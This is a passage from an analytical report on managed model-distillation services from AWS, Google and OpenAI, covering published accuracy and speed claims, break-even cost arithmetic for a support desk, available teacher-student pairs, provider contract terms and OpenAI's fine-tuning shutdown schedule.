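Plain distillation made a large difference in both categories. The evidence for the synthetic data is weaker. AWS reports an average relative gain of 5.8% from it, although the scores in the table work out to 8.5%. A bigger problem is that the "simple" category may have had as few as 23 questions, since its three scores equal 11, 18 and 19 out of 23. In that case, the student model got only one more answer right with the synthetic data. Even with three times as many questions, the gain could easily be due to chance.

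AWS concludes that distilled models can reach "accuracy comparable to models many times their size", but its discussion does not quantify the remaining gap between this student and its teacher.

AWS also reports 72% lower latency (the wait for a response) and 140% faster output. These figures compare the ordinary 3B and 405B models, and AWS took them from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 4 April 2025. They are a reasonable estimate for the student, since AWS says a distilled model has the same latency profile as the small model it was trained from. A customer would get the same speed by switching to the small model without distillation, but distillation makes that model accurate enough to use.

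### Amazon's headline figures

AWS's product page advertises distilled models that run up to 500% faster than "original models" and cost up to 75% less. It claims an accuracy loss of under 2% for uses such as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and the model answers from them. The figures date from the December 2024 preview, when AWS wrote "up to five times faster" than "original large models". Read literally, 500% faster would mean six times the speed.

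AWS does not name the teacher or student model used for these figures, or describe the test. It also doesn't say whether the 2% loss is relative or in percentage points. The speed and price figures are both "up to" figures, so they may come from different pairs of models. It is also unclear whether the 75% figure includes hosting, which preview customers had to buy by the hour.

Speed gains are smaller where AWS names the models. The Llama student's base model generates text 2.4 times as fast as the teacher. Amazon's (2025) technical report on Nova Premier, the largest model in its Nova family, lists 63 tokens a second for Premier and 150 for Nova Pro, which is also 2.4 times as fast. The wait for the first token falls from 0.9 seconds with Premier to 0.4 with Pro. That wait matters more than generation speed for a support desk that needs only a one-word label.

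The accuracy claim is hard to interpret without the student model's score before distillation. In Amazon's report, Nova Premier scored 86.3% and Nova Pro 84.6% on a test of answering factual questions with the help of web search, so Nova Pro was within 2% of the larger model without distillation. The 2% claim predates Nova Premier, so AWS must have tested other models, but those students could also have been within 2% of their teachers before distillation.

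*Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025), AWS's announcement of Nova Premier as a teacher, reports that a distilled Nova Pro was 20% more accurate than the original at calling other software and "consistently matched" the teacher. AWS gives no scores or test size. On the public function-calling benchmark in Amazon's technical report, Nova Premier scored 63.7 and Nova Pro 60.8. Raising 60.8 by 20% would give about 73, far above the teacher's score, so AWS must have used a different test on which the original Nova Pro was much further behind.

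### A student against an untrained rival

In April 2026, AWS published a more useful comparison, between a student and another company's small model, which had not been trained for the task. *Optimize video semantic search intent with Amazon Nova Model Distillation* describes a model that takes a video search such as "sunset over mountains" and sets how much weight to give to pictures, sound, speech and metadata. The existing system used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. AWS trained Nova Micro, its smallest Nova model, on 10,000 examples written by the teacher, Nova Premier.

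The test used 100 further examples, also labelled by Premier. Another model, Claude Sonnet, graded each answer from 1 to 5 on how close its weights were to Premier's and how good its reasoning was. The student and Haiku both scored 4.0. The student took 833 milliseconds on average and Haiku 1,741, and AWS reports a cost saving of over 95%. (AWS's table gives Haiku's prices per thousand tokens. They should be per million, and the 95% is right on that basis.)

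The student did well, but the test favoured it over Haiku. Answers scored higher if they resembled Premier's, and only the student had been trained to copy Premier. AWS didn't test either model on searches from real users, and it gives no score for the untrained Nova Micro. It shows two of that model's answers, both in the wrong format, which a stricter prompt or a few solved examples might have fixed.

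Customer stories add little to the measurements. ZenML's *Bilingual Named Entity Recognition for Cargo Logistics Using Model Distillation* describes a team at IBS Software that needed to extract key terms from cargo messages in two languages. The team first tried and failed to distill a model itself with open-source tools. This failure is some evidence that a managed service saves work, but not that it produces more accurate student models. Independent accuracy tests of the services are scarce, and the Artificial Analysis figures cover only the speed of ordinary models.

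### Most of the tested models are gone

These results are all historical, because AWS has since removed or restricted the models they used. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Bedrock removed Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.2 3B on 7 July 2026. It removed Nova Premier on 14 September, according to AWS's *Nova Premier*. On 30 September, AWS moved Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B to "Legacy" status, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs.

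AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation* still listed several of the retired models as teachers and students in September 2026. The only listed pairs that appear to contain no retired or Legacy models are Nova Pro with Nova Lite and Nova Pro with Nova Micro. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reported that Amazon was cutting back development of several other Nova models.

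OpenAI also offers fewer options than it did. Its November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, gives fine-tuning prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It marks both as deprecated, and new users cannot fine-tune either model. A buyer in December 2026 therefore cannot repeat any of the tests above on the same service with the same models.

### When a student pays for itself

A student costs money up front and then saves some on every request. The number of requests needed to break even is

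N = (S + T + H) / (c_teacher − c_student)

where S is the cost of the teacher's training answers, T is the cost of training, and H is any fixed hosting charge. The two costs in the denominator are per request.

Suppose the support desk already has access to OpenAI's fine-tuning and wants to replace GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. I.e. the teacher is a current frontier model and the student is an old small one. The calculation assumes:

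- 5,000 training tickets, with one teacher answer for each;
- 500 input tokens and 10 output tokens per ticket for both models, with no reasoning tokens;
- three passes through the training data;
- standard prices, with no discounts for cached input or batches;
- no fixed hosting charge, since OpenAI bills fine-tuned models by the token.

OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Astra. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 and $3.20, and training costs $5 per million tokens. This gives:

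c_teacher = (500 × $8 + 10 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.0044

c_student = (500 × $0.80 + 10 × $3.20) / 1,000,000 = $0.000432

S = 5,000 × $0.0044 = $22

T = 5,000 × 510 × 3 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $38.25

N = $60.25 / $0.003968 ≈ 15,200 tickets

At 5,000 tickets a day, the desk breaks even in about three days and then saves nearly $20 a day, or about $7,200 a year.

Staff time affects the break-even point more than anything on the price list. If an engineer costs $600 a day and spends two days preparing the data and checking the student model, the upfront cost rises to $1,260. The desk then needs to handle about 318,000 tickets to recover that cost, which takes just over two months.

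Distillation saves more per ticket when the teacher reasons before answering. If Astra writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each label, its cost per ticket rises to $0.0164. A student trained only on the labels writes no reasoning, so its cost per ticket doesn't rise. The teacher's training answers also cost more, but the break-even point, excluding staff time, still falls to about 7,500 tickets.

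The teacher's answers can also become the largest upfront cost. TechInformed put the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 at $12 per million output tokens. At that rate, generating four 2,000-token answers for each of 1,000 prompts, Google's recommended minimum, would cost $96. Generating answers at the service's upper limits, with five 24,000-token answers for each of 50,000 prompts, would cost $72,000.

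### Hosting billed by the hour

Hosting charged by time can cancel out the savings from distillation for a customer with modest traffic. Bedrock lets customers import and run their own models. In AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, hosting cost $0.05718 per unit per minute in August 2026. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs two units, so running it all day costs about $165, or $4,940 for a 30-day month.

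To isolate the effect of hosting, keep the $60.25 in upfront costs and Astra's price, and set the student's cost per ticket to zero. The break-even point for the first month becomes

N = ($60.25 + $4,940) / $0.0044 ≈ 1,136,000 tickets

The desk would need about 1,560 tickets an hour, day and night, to cover hosting, but it handles only 150,000 a month, or about 210 an hour. At that volume, it would pay $165 a day for hosting to avoid paying OpenAI $22 a day. Waiting longer would not recover the difference, because hosting is billed every month.

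The desk can avoid most of this cost if its tickets can wait. Bedrock bills imported models in five-minute windows and shuts them down when no requests arrive. Each window costs $0.57, about as much as sending 130 tickets to Astra. If the desk sorted its tickets in one window every hour, hosting would cost under $14 a day, and the desk would recover its $60.25 in a little over a week. The model may take tens of seconds to restart each time, which is too slow for live chat.

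Some services have removed the hourly charge. During the 2024 preview, AWS required customers to buy hourly capacity for every distilled model. Since July 2025, it has let them run custom Nova models on demand at the same price per token as the ordinary model. OpenAI charges more for a custom model. Its *GPT-4.1 mini* page lists prices of $0.40 and $1.60 for the ordinary model, half those of the fine-tuned version.

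Training can be very cheap. AWS News Feed's *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) describes a Nova fine-tuning job that took an hour and a half and cost $2.18. The same amount would pay for less than twenty minutes of hosting the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### A newer small model with a good prompt

The calculation so far assumes that the desk would otherwise keep paying for Astra. It may have a cheaper option, a newer small model with a good prompt and no training. If that model is accurate enough, its cost should replace the teacher's in the denominator:

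N = (S + T + H) / (c_alternative − c_student)

The next table uses the same 500 input and 10 output tokens per ticket and the same $60.25 in upfront costs. The fine-tuned model is GPT-4.1 mini, which costs $0.43 per thousand tickets. The prices for Google's Gemma models are from Bedrock in August 2026, and the rest are OpenAI's from November.

| What the desk would otherwise use | Cost of 1,000 tickets | Tickets needed to break even |
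|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.50 | 11,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.40 | 15,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.10 | 90,200 |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 mini | $0.22 | Never |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.07 | Never |
| GPT-6 Luna | about $0.06 | Never |
| Gemma 4 E2B | $0.02 | Never |

Luna's figure is an estimate. OpenAI lists Luna at $0.05 and $0.25 per million tokens on the slower Flex tier. Other models cost half their standard price on that tier, so the table uses twice Luna's Flex rates.

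In the first two rows, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which alone raises the break-even point by 28%. The effect grows as the alternative's price approaches the student's. If OpenAI halved the price of Sol, its cheaper model, the break-even point would rise from 90,200 tickets (18 days) to about 511,000 (more than three months).

Distillation can't save money at any volume of tickets if the alternative model costs less per ticket than the student. The student costs almost eight times as much per ticket as Luna, partly because it is built on an older model and partly because OpenAI charges extra for fine-tuned versions. The desk could add 3,700 tokens of instructions and solved examples to every ticket it sends to Luna and still pay slightly less than it would for the student.

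A student built on a cheaper model can still cost less than Luna. A custom Nova Micro would cost about $0.02 per thousand tickets at the prices AWS gave in April 2026. But a desk with 5,000 tickets a day would save only about $66 a year by switching from Luna to it, less than the cost of a morning of an engineer's time. A company with 100 times as many tickets would save $6,600 a year, which could make the switch worthwhile.

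A better small model can also be released before the student has paid for itself. Suppose the desk distills a student to replace Sol, and ten days later a model like Luna comes out and proves accurate enough. By then the student has recovered about $33 of the $60.25 it cost. Customers who expect new models every few months should estimate savings using only the requests they are likely to make before the next release.

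### The cost of wrong answers

These calculations treat the models as equally accurate. In practice a small difference in accuracy can outweigh the whole difference in price. If d is the student's extra error rate compared with the alternative, and L is the cost of each error, the formula becomes

N = (S + T + H) / (c_alternative − c_student − d × L)

Suppose each misrouted ticket costs 50 cents in staff time to fix. Replacing Astra saves the desk about 0.4 cents per ticket, but a student that misroutes two more tickets in every hundred adds one cent per ticket. The desk saves money only if the student's accuracy stays within about 0.8 percentage points of Astra's. An accuracy loss of just under two points might fit Amazon's advertised figure, but the desk would still lose money.

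By the same arithmetic, a student that looks too expensive can still save money. If it makes two fewer errors per hundred tickets than Luna, each ticket saves a cent in staff time and costs less than 0.04 cents more to process. The desk would then break even after about 6,300 tickets, although the table lists "never".

The desk therefore needs to measure accuracy much more precisely than the published tests do. If exactly one of the two models is right on a tenth of tickets, the desk would need about 12,000 tickets with human-checked labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8-point difference in accuracy. OpenAI's wine test used 300 reviews, and AWS's video test used 100 examples.

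## Which teachers customers may use, and for what

The savings calculated above assume that the support desk can train a student on answers from GPT-6.2 Astra. Only a desk that already had access to OpenAI's fine-tuning can do this, because OpenAI accepts no new fine-tuning customers. A firm that starts looking in December 2026 has worse options. Amazon offers an older model of its own as the teacher. Google offers Gemini 3.1 Pro to customers it has approved, and an open-weight Chinese model to everyone else. A few very large companies seem to have negotiated better options in private.

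### The pairs on offer

Each service specifies which teacher models can train which student models. The table combines the providers' lists with AWS's retirement dates because AWS left retired models on its list.

| Service | Teacher | Students | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova Pro | Nova Lite, Nova Micro | Open in autumn 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova Premier | Nova Pro, Nova Lite, Nova Micro | Closed: AWS removed the teacher on 14 September 2026 |
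| Amazon Bedrock | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.3 70B | Closed: AWS removed the teacher on 7 July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | No new jobs since 30 September 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Claude 3 Haiku | Added in May 2025, unavailable by September 2026 |
| Google, Gemini service | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Approved projects only, mid-2026 |
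| Google, open models | GLM 5.2 | Qwen 3 (4B to 32B), Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | Open to ordinary Google Cloud projects, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Any OpenAI model whose answers the customer has saved | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Existing fine-tuning customers only, November 2026 |

That leaves Nova Pro's two pairs on Bedrock. *Amazon models*, an independent tracker, lists the three models in those pairs as active. AWS also closes Legacy models, such as the remaining Llama teachers, to new customers, and existing customers may lose access to a Legacy model if they don't use it for 15 days.

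AWS has also stopped adding teachers. Every teacher on its list was there by 1 May 2025, when the service left preview. AWS launched a newer small model, Nova 2 Lite, in December 2025, but does not list it as a student. Over the same period, AWS added other ways to customise a model. *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records the addition of reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, in December 2025, and support for open-weight models in February 2026. Distillation looks like a low priority by comparison, though AWS has not said so.

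The support desk could still use Nova Pro to train Nova Micro. AWS advises customers to pick a teacher that is much larger than the student and already good at similar tasks. Nova Pro dates from December 2024, so the desk should first check that Nova Pro sorts tickets better than the newest small models do without extra training.

Google's service for open models is the easiest to join. Google Cloud gives every project enough quota to run at least one tuning job at a time. The teacher is GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and customers pay separately for its answers. The eight student models range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. A customer can also start from a model it has already tuned, if it has the same architecture as one Google supports.

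### Approval for the Gemini service

To use Gemini 3.1 Pro as a teacher, a customer has to contact a Google sales representative or email the tuning team. If Google agrees, it adds the customer's project to an allowlist. According to Google Cloud, access lasts for "an initial 30-day period", which implies that Google can extend it, but Google has published no criteria for doing so. Thirty days is probably enough to train and test a ticket sorter, but a desk that wanted to retrain it every quarter, as its products changed, would need Google to renew its access.

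A project newly approved for Gemini distillation can run up to four jobs at once, all in a single Google data region. Customers cannot encrypt a job with keys they manage themselves, which may rule the service out for firms with strict data rules. Customers can continue training an earlier student only if the same service produced it, so a Gemini 2.5 Flash model that the desk had fine-tuned in the ordinary way would not qualify.

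In its published instructions, Google asks applicants for a project number, but not what the student is for or what the prompts contain. Google's staff may well ask about these by email, but the published conditions seem designed more to ration computing capacity than to review tasks. For example, Google recommends a dedicated project for reasons of "performance and resource management", and the quota exists to share capacity among early customers.

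### How Anthropic's models left Bedrock distillation

Bedrock was once the main place to customise Anthropic's models. AWS opened Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning in November 2024 and advertised Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude (*Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). A month later, AWS included Anthropic's models in the distillation preview. In May 2025, Classmethod listed a new pair, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as the teacher and Claude 3 Haiku as the student.

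By September 2026 AWS had put a notice above its list of teacher-student pairs: "Distillation is not currently available for Anthropic models on Amazon Bedrock." AWS added that it had no confirmed timeline for restoring support. It did not say why or when the change happened, and neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have done so elsewhere.

The available records show only that Anthropic's models left the service between May 2025 and September 2026. The Bedrock change log for February 2025 to late August 2026 doesn't mention the removal, but it is a poor guide because it also omits the general release of distillation in May 2025. AWS's product page still named Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 as a teacher in July 2026, but the page was probably out of date, since it also named retired Llama models.

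Part of the explanation may be that AWS was retiring Claude 3 Haiku, the student model for Claude distillation. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Haiku became a Legacy model on 10 March 2026 in the Oregon region, where AWS ran Claude distillation jobs, and was due for removal on 10 September. Legacy status alone would have blocked new training jobs. AWS required the student to come from the teacher's family, so without a newer Claude student on the list, a Claude teacher would have had no model to train.

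This doesn't explain the notice, however. AWS also retired its Llama student models but left them on the list without comment. It removed the Anthropic rows and wrote of distillation being "restored", which sounds more like a suspension than a retirement. AWS or Anthropic could have had a commercial, legal or technical reason for this, but no public information indicates which.

### How the teachers compare with the best models on sale

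Bedrock customers can buy access to much stronger models than the ones they can distill. By June 2026, Channy had announced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in the AWS News Blog. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* explains how to call the later Claude Opus 5.5, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives the retirement terms for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The support desk can pay to have any of these models label its tickets, but it cannot select one as the teacher in a distillation job.

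The gap is even wider if the comparison includes models sold elsewhere. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Neither Amazon nor Google lists any of the three as a teacher. The strongest teacher that either company lists from its own range is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had come out by February 2026. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

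One might conclude that no self-serve product now offers a new customer a current frontier teacher. For three of the four main providers that is correct:

- **Amazon** lets a new customer start a job without approval, but only with Nova Pro, which is two years old.
- **Google** requires approval for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its self-serve teacher, GLM 5.2, is far more recent than Nova Pro, but the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months.
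- **OpenAI** sells a frontier model, and existing customers can train GPT-4.1 mini on its answers until the closure in January 2027. New customers cannot.

The general claim is less certain for Microsoft. Azure runs its own fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's decision to close its service doesn't determine what Azure allows. If a new Azure customer can store answers from a GPT-6 model and train a smaller model on them, the claim is false. It is safer to limit the claim to Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

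Amazon's newest model, Ergo, is a different kind of possible teacher because customers can download it and run it on their own machines (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*). Amazon released the open-weight model, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and is meant for software engineering and long tasks, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. Haranas's account of the eight main launches there includes no distillation product. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invited companies to "fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). A firm with enough hardware could have Ergo label its tickets and train a small model on the labels. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Herrera that Ergo "doesn't leapfrog anyone", however, so it would not count as a frontier teacher.

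Customers can fine-tune some closed models. Amazon lets customers fine-tune its Nova models on Bedrock, approved Google customers train Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some OpenAI customers can still train GPT-4.1. Herrera contrasts Ergo with closed models "that can't be fine-tuned by other companies". That description is too broad, but it is accurate for the newest and strongest closed models, which companies rarely let customers train.

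A customer could still distill a frontier model without using a provider's distillation service. The desk could buy labels from Claude Opus 5.5 through the API, save them, and fine-tune an open-weight model on its own machines. Whether the desk is allowed to do this depends on its contract.

### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon all limit how their models can be used to build rivals. The wording described here is from 2025, and the companies revise it often. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to contracts, recorded two versions of AWS's service terms four days apart in May 2026.

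OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products, with two exceptions. Customers could use the output to fine-tune models that OpenAI provided, which is why using the distillation service did not breach the terms. They could also use the output to train models meant mainly to classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute those models or sell them to others.

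The second exception covers the support desk almost exactly. The desk's student sorts tickets into categories and stays inside the firm, so the desk could save OpenAI's labels and train an open-weight model on them without using a distillation service. The firm would lose the exception if it sold the ticket sorter to other companies, or if the student wrote replies to customers, because that is more than classifying. In either case, the firm would have to argue that its student does not compete with OpenAI.

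That argument might succeed, since a ticket sorter is a poor substitute for a general model. But OpenAI also sells its general models for sorting tickets. The exception for classifiers suggests that OpenAI's lawyers thought the ban might otherwise cover them. "Compete" is vague enough that a careful firm would ask OpenAI before selling anything.

Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product, and gave training competing AI models as an example. Unlike OpenAI's terms, they made no exception for classifiers, but they allowed uses that Anthropic expressly approved. Distillation on Bedrock qualifies, as would distillation under a private agreement with a partner. These terms may still apply to customers who buy Claude through Amazon. ConductAtlas reports that under the May 2026 version of AWS's terms, customers of Claude Platform on AWS must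 also comply with Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. That service is separate from Bedrock, and Anthropic processes its customers' data outside AWS.

Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from developing models that compete with it, and Google Cloud had a similar rule for its AI services. AWS's service terms also prohibited using its AI services to develop a similar or competing product. Customers who train a student inside either company's distillation service are unlikely to break these rules, because the provider chose the base model and runs the training. The risk begins when a customer uses the teacher's answers outside the service.

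Open-weight models usually have looser conditions. Since Llama 3.1, Meta's licence has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's output, as long as the name of any such model they distribute begins with "Llama". Meta's earlier licences prohibited using the output to improve any other large language model. Z.ai released earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. This may be why Google could pair a Z.ai teacher with students from two other developers.

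The bans protect the providers' business and match the safety proposal only by accident. They rule out a general-purpose student that could replace the teacher, and OpenAI's exception favours narrow students that stay in-house. But a narrow student that writes scam messages would not compete with anyone's product, so preventing it is left to the separate usage policies, which apply to harmful uses whatever the size of the model.

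### One provider for teacher and student

AWS told preview customers that the teacher and student had to be from the same model family, and every pair it has listed since then follows that rule. It lists pairs within the Nova and Llama families, and used to list pairs within the Claude family. In Google's Gemini service and OpenAI's service, the teacher and student also come from the same company.

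Distillation does not require the teacher and student to come from the same developer, as Google's mixed pairs of open models show. Llama's licence did not require it either, at least from version 3.1. But a rule that keeps each developer's answers out of its rivals' models is a simple way for a platform like Bedrock to respect several developers' terms at once.

The rule excludes some of the best combinations. The support desk might find that a Claude model labels tickets most accurately and that Nova Micro is the cheapest to run, but Bedrock would never have let it use Claude to train Nova Micro. It would have had to accept a more expensive student or a weaker teacher. The rule also means that if a developer retires its last trainable small model, customers can no longer use its larger models as teachers. This could be what happened to Claude.

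A developer has more control when the teacher and student are both its own models. It keeps its rights over both, and it can decide which of its models are safe or cheap enough to open to training. If it lets customers use its teacher to train a rival's open-weight model, it has no such control over the student once a customer exports the weights.

### Private agreements

The largest companies may not be limited to these lists. Some Amazon engineers are distilling Anthropic's models into smaller, cheaper ones for internal use, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*. Amazon reportedly has "certain rights" to use the models this way, but the only source for this is one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

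The reported motive is that, from 2027, Amazon will pay Anthropic for each token the models process, instead of paying for computing time by the hour as it does now. Amazon's engineers will then have to weigh the cost of each token, as the support desk does. The Information reported that the change could raise Amazon's costs sharply, and that the company was also considering OpenAI's models and its own Nova models as alternatives.

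An Amazon spokesperson denied that the expanded partnership would raise costs, and Anthropic pointed to the lower price of its models relative to their performance. In the replies The Decoder gives, neither company confirmed or denied that Amazon may distill Claude. The expanded partnership is therefore confirmed, but the distillation and the right to do it have only been reported in the press.

If the report is right, Amazon can use Claude as a teacher, which it no longer lets its own customers do. The restriction "for internal use" would stop Amazon from selling the students. The report does not identify the small models that Amazon's engineers train. If they are Nova models, Amazon is also exempt from the one-family rule that it imposed on Bedrock customers.

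Apple and Google have confirmed more about their agreement. In a joint statement in January 2026, they said that the next generation of Apple's foundation models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology, as part of a multi-year collaboration. They did not specify whether Apple would fine-tune a Gemini model, distill one, or do both. The Information reported in March 2026 that Apple could distill Gemini into smaller models, including ones that run on its devices. The Decoder compares Amazon's reported rights to this arrangement.

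A student model on a phone has to work without Google's servers, so Apple would need far broader rights than Google gives the approved users of its distillation service. Any limits Google set on Apple's students are in a private contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Google reviews the students or whether Apple may train them for any task.

### Distillation without permission

Some companies are accused of distilling models without the kind of permission that Amazon and Apple reportedly negotiated. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used its models' outputs for distillation. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee. That same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million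 exchanges with Claude. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they do not show how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models.

DeepSeek had answered part of OpenAI's charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying base model had trained on web pages containing text by other AI models. That reply came before Anthropic's accusations. The dispute has affected who may buy Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are from countries it does not serve, including China, and gave distillation as one of its concerns. There is no comparable evidence that the dispute has affected the paid distillation services. AWS's notice about Anthropic's models does not mention the accusations, and suspending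 the service would have done little to prevent such copying, because the accounts Anthropic described used ordinary access to Claude. A Bedrock customer could only use Claude to train another Claude model, which stayed on Amazon's servers.

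## Hosting, model weights and shutdown dates

A student model trained through OpenAI, Bedrock or the Gemini service is hosted, meaning it stays on the provider's servers. The customer can send it requests but cannot copy its weights. Google's service for open models instead exports the student by putting its weights in the customer's storage, and the customer can then run it on any suitable machine. A provider can monitor, suspend or retire a hosted student at any time, but it has almost no such control over an exported one.

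On 14 January 2027, OpenAI plans to shut down the last hosted base models that it let customers fine-tune. Every student model built on them will stop working the same day.

### What the host controls

Every request to a hosted student passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can look for abuse and cut off whoever is responsible. In November 2026, Google began letting companies that resell Gemini label each request with an anonymous user ID, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. If one user breaks Google's rules, Google can now act against that person and leave the rest of the company's project running. Previously, a single abuser could cause every user of a project to lose access.

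The host also sets the price. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. A customer who switches providers over a price rise cannot take a hosted student model with them.

Finally, the host can retire the model. On Azure, requests to a retired model return the error "410 Gone", the standard web code for something permanently removed. Hosting therefore lets the provider withdraw a student model everywhere at once if it turns out to give dangerous help. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods for safety reasons.

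None of this works on an exported student. Google Cloud saves the student as ordinary weight files, along with up to 10 checkpoints from training, and tells customers they can deploy it outside Google. The example student in its instructions, Qwen 3 4B, has about four billion weights, which take up about 8 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A good gaming computer can run a model of that size. Google cannot switch off a copy stored elsewhere, even if it closes the customer's account or drops Qwen 3 from the service, though it could still claim a breach of contract.

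In return, the customer takes on the host's work, including renting or buying the machine. Judging by the earlier hosting figures, this can cost a small support desk more than the frontier model it wanted to replace.

### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It has closed the platform in stages, starting with the organisations that used it least.

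| Date | What ended or is due to end |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Students built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models |
| 31 October 2026 | Changes to existing tests in Evals |
| 30 November 2026 | The Evals dashboard and API |
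| 15 December 2026 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all students built on them |

The December deadline is recent. OpenAI had promised active customers that they could start jobs until 6 January 2027, and its published schedule still gave that date in mid-November. Digital Matters quotes a later notice in which OpenAI made the cutoff about three weeks earlier.

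The July rule depended on whether a customer had run its student model recently, regardless of how much it had spent on training. A retailer that used its student only during the Christmas season would have lost the right to retrain it in the summer.

OpenAI also confused some customers about when their student models would stop working. It first wrote that they would run until the base model was "deprecated". But in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a deprecated model is one whose retirement OpenAI has announced, and it keeps working until its shutdown date. A reply in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* pointed out that OpenAI must have meant the shutdown. OpenAI's November schedule confirms this, since it gives fine-tuned models the same shutdown dates as their base models.

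### No tunable base model survives

In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, a developer listed OpenAI's models and marked those that customers could fine-tune. The list included several GPT-5 models, but the developer marked only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four are due to end on 14 January. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) also concludes that customers will have no OpenAI base model on which to retrain their student models.

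OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, and directs them to its sales team. It gives no price and does not say whether the offer covers fine-tuned models. Dedicated capacity is probably worthwhile only for a company with far more traffic than a support desk has.

OpenAI also gave only three months' notice of the January shutdown, which it announced on 14 October. Digital Matters notes that it gave no reason. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. In May, a participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* had reassured a worried customer that they could expect six months' notice.

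These dates ruin the support desk's savings from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Replacing GPT-6.2 Astra with that student saves about $20 a day, but a student that starts work on 15 December will run for only 30 days:

30 × 5,000 tickets × $0.003968 ≈ $595

That covers the $60 spent on the teacher's answers and training, but not the $1,200 for two days of an engineer's time, so the desk would lose about $665. To recover all of its costs by 14 January, it needed the student running by about 11 November. The desk can't save the projected $7,200 a year, because no OpenAI student has a year left.

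Customers whose student models were shut down in October had a similar problem. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that the fine-tuned models on that list would not come back. OpenAI suggested replacement base models, but these do not include what the students had learned. For students built on GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano, which is due to shut down on 1 April 2027.

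### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company argued that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. It also said it would add no new models or features to the platform while winding it down.

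This was a reversal for OpenAI, which in a 2025 guide for businesses had compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a suit altered by a tailor.

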